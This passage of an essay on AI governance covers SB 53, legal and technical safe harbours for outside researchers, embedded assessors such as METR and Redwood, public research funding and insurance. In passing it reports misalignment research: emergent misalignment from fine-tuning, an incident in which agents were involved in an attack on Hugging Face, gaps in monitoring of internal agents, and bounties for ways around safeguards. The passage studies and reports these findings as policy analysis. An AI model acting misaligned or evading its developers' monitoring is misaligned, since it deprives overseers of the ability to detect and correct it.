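In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation, about every eight minutes. At that rate of sales, the EU's maximum penalty, 3 per cent of annual turnover, would be about $2 billion.

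In December 2025 Anthropic issued a separate framework to comply with the law alongside its voluntary policy, and Stelling and colleagues judged the voluntary policy more comprehensive. This early sign is discouraging because it fits the concern that companies promise less when breaking a promise can bring a fine, though one case proves little.

A more favourable view is that SB 53 is a first step towards better rules. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, present it as a way to collect evidence for later laws, and argue that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If those laws define reportable incidents as narrowly as California's does, they will fail to cover many of the same surprises.

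### Researchers outside the companies

Truthful AI needed no special access to find emergent misalignment, because it used a fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to ordinary customers. Such research can still put outsiders at risk. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) draws on a 2024 review of seven AI companies' policies and reports that none fully protected independent evaluation. Terms of service often forbade the tests that reveal faults, and a researcher who ran those tests could lose an account or be sued under American laws against computer hacking and bypassing copy protection.

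Klyman and colleagues propose a legal and a technical safe harbour for researchers. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under the technical one, it would not suspend their accounts or slow their access. Both would cover any kind of flaw, so researchers would not need to fit their questions to a list. To stop attackers from posing as researchers, independent reviewers could vet applicants in advance or hear appeals after a suspension.

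By February 2025 some companies had adopted parts of the proposal:

| Company | Protection or reward |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Legal protection for research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, for academic safety research |
| Anthropic | Payments for new, general ways around its safeguards in high-risk areas such as weapons and cybersecurity |
| Cohere | Permission for stress tests and attacks, without an explicit legal promise |
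| Google and Meta | Payments and legal protection for traditional security research only |

Anthropic paid for new methods of attack only when they involved dangers it had already named, so someone who discovered emergent misalignment would have had no obvious prize to claim.

People who find flaws also need somewhere to report them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of every kind of flaw, and a shared centre that passes reports to all the developers and users who may be affected. The shared centre matters most for the economic problem, because rivals would learn through it about flaws that the first company to hear of them might keep to itself.

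### Assessors inside the companies

Outside researchers rarely see training data or unreleased models, and the auditing game suggested how much such access can matter. In 2026 companies began to give this access to selected organisations, on terms that vary a good deal.

| Arrangement | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators under the EU code | The released model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards | The company can normally delay publication by up to 30 business days |
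| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's internal evidence for 26 June to 13 July | They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response |
| METR at Anthropic | Access like an employee's for six METR staff | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | An agreed scope for each organisation | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

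Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners have a legal right to be there, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. OpenAI announced its agreements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). An assessor whose access depends on the company has some reason to avoid offending it, even with the right to publish.

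The Hugging Face investigation shows how an investigation's scope can protect a company. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators, however, examined a period that began in late June. They could describe what the agents had done, but could not judge whether managers should have acted sooner.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows that access to unpublished evidence can change an outside reviewer's judgment. In October 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) tentatively agrees, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and gives less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It calls the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling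 out misalignment" and doubts that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Outside access can also lead to fixes. METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents, and found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

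These results concern misalignment, a danger the assessors set out to study. They could follow up surprises, but the four organisations mainly examine models, and none is likely to spend a year studying their users. A company that wanted broader inquiry could give similar access to a psychologist or an economist.

### Public money

A public funder has no AI product to sell, so it does not lose customers over bad news. Its researchers can also publish, so every developer can use what they find. But public funding is small compared with what AI companies spend. The UK's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It therefore spent roughly $21 billion in three months,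 a rate that would use up the institute's annual budget in less than half a day.

The comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending, because OpenAI spends most of its money on building and running its products. A fairer comparison would use each company's spending on broad inquiry, which the companies do not publish. Discovery can also be cheap, as it was for emergent misalignment.

The larger difficulty for a public funder may be patience. In the earlier invented example, a search cost $10 million and had a 2 per cent chance of finding a real danger. The institute's whole budget would buy about nine searches a year. After five years, there would still be a 40 per cent chance that none had found a danger, even though each was worth its cost on average. A minister looking for savings might well close the programme.

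Governments also tell their AI institutes which risks to study. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June, the US government told its equivalent body to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, a category that leaves out dangers nobody has discovered yet. The British institute still does some broader research. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it surveyed about 2,000 people and found that a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year.

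Shared computing would let researchers choose their own questions. In 2023 a US government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource. That is about $430 million a year, roughly what it costs to develop one leading model. A much smaller pilot began in 2024. SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but it requires only a plan by January 2027, and even that depends on the legislature setting money aside. Public computing also would not give researchers access to the models that companies keep for themselves.

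The conditions attached to a grant may matter as much as its size. The US Atomic Energy Commission let Rowland use some of its money to study CFCs. A funder that demanded the results listed in the original proposal would have prevented that work.

### What insurers can price

An insurer that covers AI accidents has a financial reason to learn about them, and can charge careless companies more. But it usually bases its prices on past losses or on events it can describe. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has imagined. It contrasts AI with medicine, where doctors may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver but know what liver damage looks like.

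The simplest insurance model adds up the losses from events that occur at random. Suppose past claims show two AI failures a year costing $10 million each, for an expected annual loss of $20 million. If somebody describes a plausible disaster that would cost $2 billion, and underwriters put its chance at 1 in 100 a year, the expected annual loss doubles to $40 million. The model adds nothing to the premium for a disaster that nobody has described, however large the loss would be.

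Carpenter and colleagues therefore propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate their probability and cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses from a specified attack in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Keeping the teams separate should stop the writers from exaggerating the probability of a favourite scenario and the underwriters from dismissing anything without a precedent. This method can explore a broad range of risks at low cost, but it can find only what the writers can imagine. The researchers whom Truthful AI surveyed did not expect emergent misalignment, so a scenario team might have missed it too.

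Insurers can also pay for a search. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which studied people seriously hurt in cars that had done well in its crash tests. Many of the crashes involved only the car's outer front corner. The institute built a test for this in 2012, and only 3 of the first 11 luxury cars tested performed acceptably or better. The insurers could share the cost because they pay for injuries in every make of car. But they also had records of real crashes to learn from, so this model works better for latent harms that have begun to appear than for those that have not.

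Some insurers would prefer not to cover AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude it from certain policies. Insurance can also reward companies for not knowing about dangers, as in the earlier example, particularly since applicants usually have to disclose known dangers.

### Cost, speed, secrecy and blind spots

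Complying with rules costs money, which is harder on small companies. SB 53 partly avoids this by reserving its main duties for large developers, and the EU code lets smaller companies report in less detail. For the largest companies, the time compliance takes matters more than the money. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while rival models now appear within days of one another. The delay hurts a company less if its rivals have to wait too, but rivals the rule doesn't cover can carry on without waiting.

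The best evidence that safety rules can slow innovation comes from medicines. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell by more than half after the 1962 reforms, and argued that patients lost more than they gained. Other economists attribute part of the fall to a shortage of promising discoveries. Still, patients can die waiting for a good drug, and delaying an AI model that doctors would have used could do similar harm. This is a stronger objection to licensing every model than to safe harbours or public research, which need not delay releases.

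Companies also have good reasons to keep some findings private. A full description of a weakness can help attackers, and an assessor with deep access might leak trade secrets. Short delays and narrow redactions can deal with much of this. Aviation has a system that could be a model for sharing other findings. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of unsafe events from American pilots and others, and published them with identifying details removed. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA receives the reports but the aviation regulator decides on penalties, so pilots do not have to report themselves to the body that could punish them. California could adapt this approach for AI incidents that cause no harm.

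Regulators also overlook some risks, partly because they often write rules in response to the last disaster and recruit from the same small group of experts as the companies. Three people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify* have since moved, one to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that receives SB 53 reports. Such moves spread knowledge, but they may also spread assumptions about which dangers deserve attention.

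Several funders with different interests would be less likely to all overlook the same risks. Each could reserve part of its budget for questions outside its mandate. Reserving a tenth would match the earlier calculation in which broad inquiry was a third as productive as directed testing. Reviewers would have to judge those proposals without asking which known danger they address. Some would look as unpromising as Lovelock's plan to measure CFCs on the way to Antarctica.
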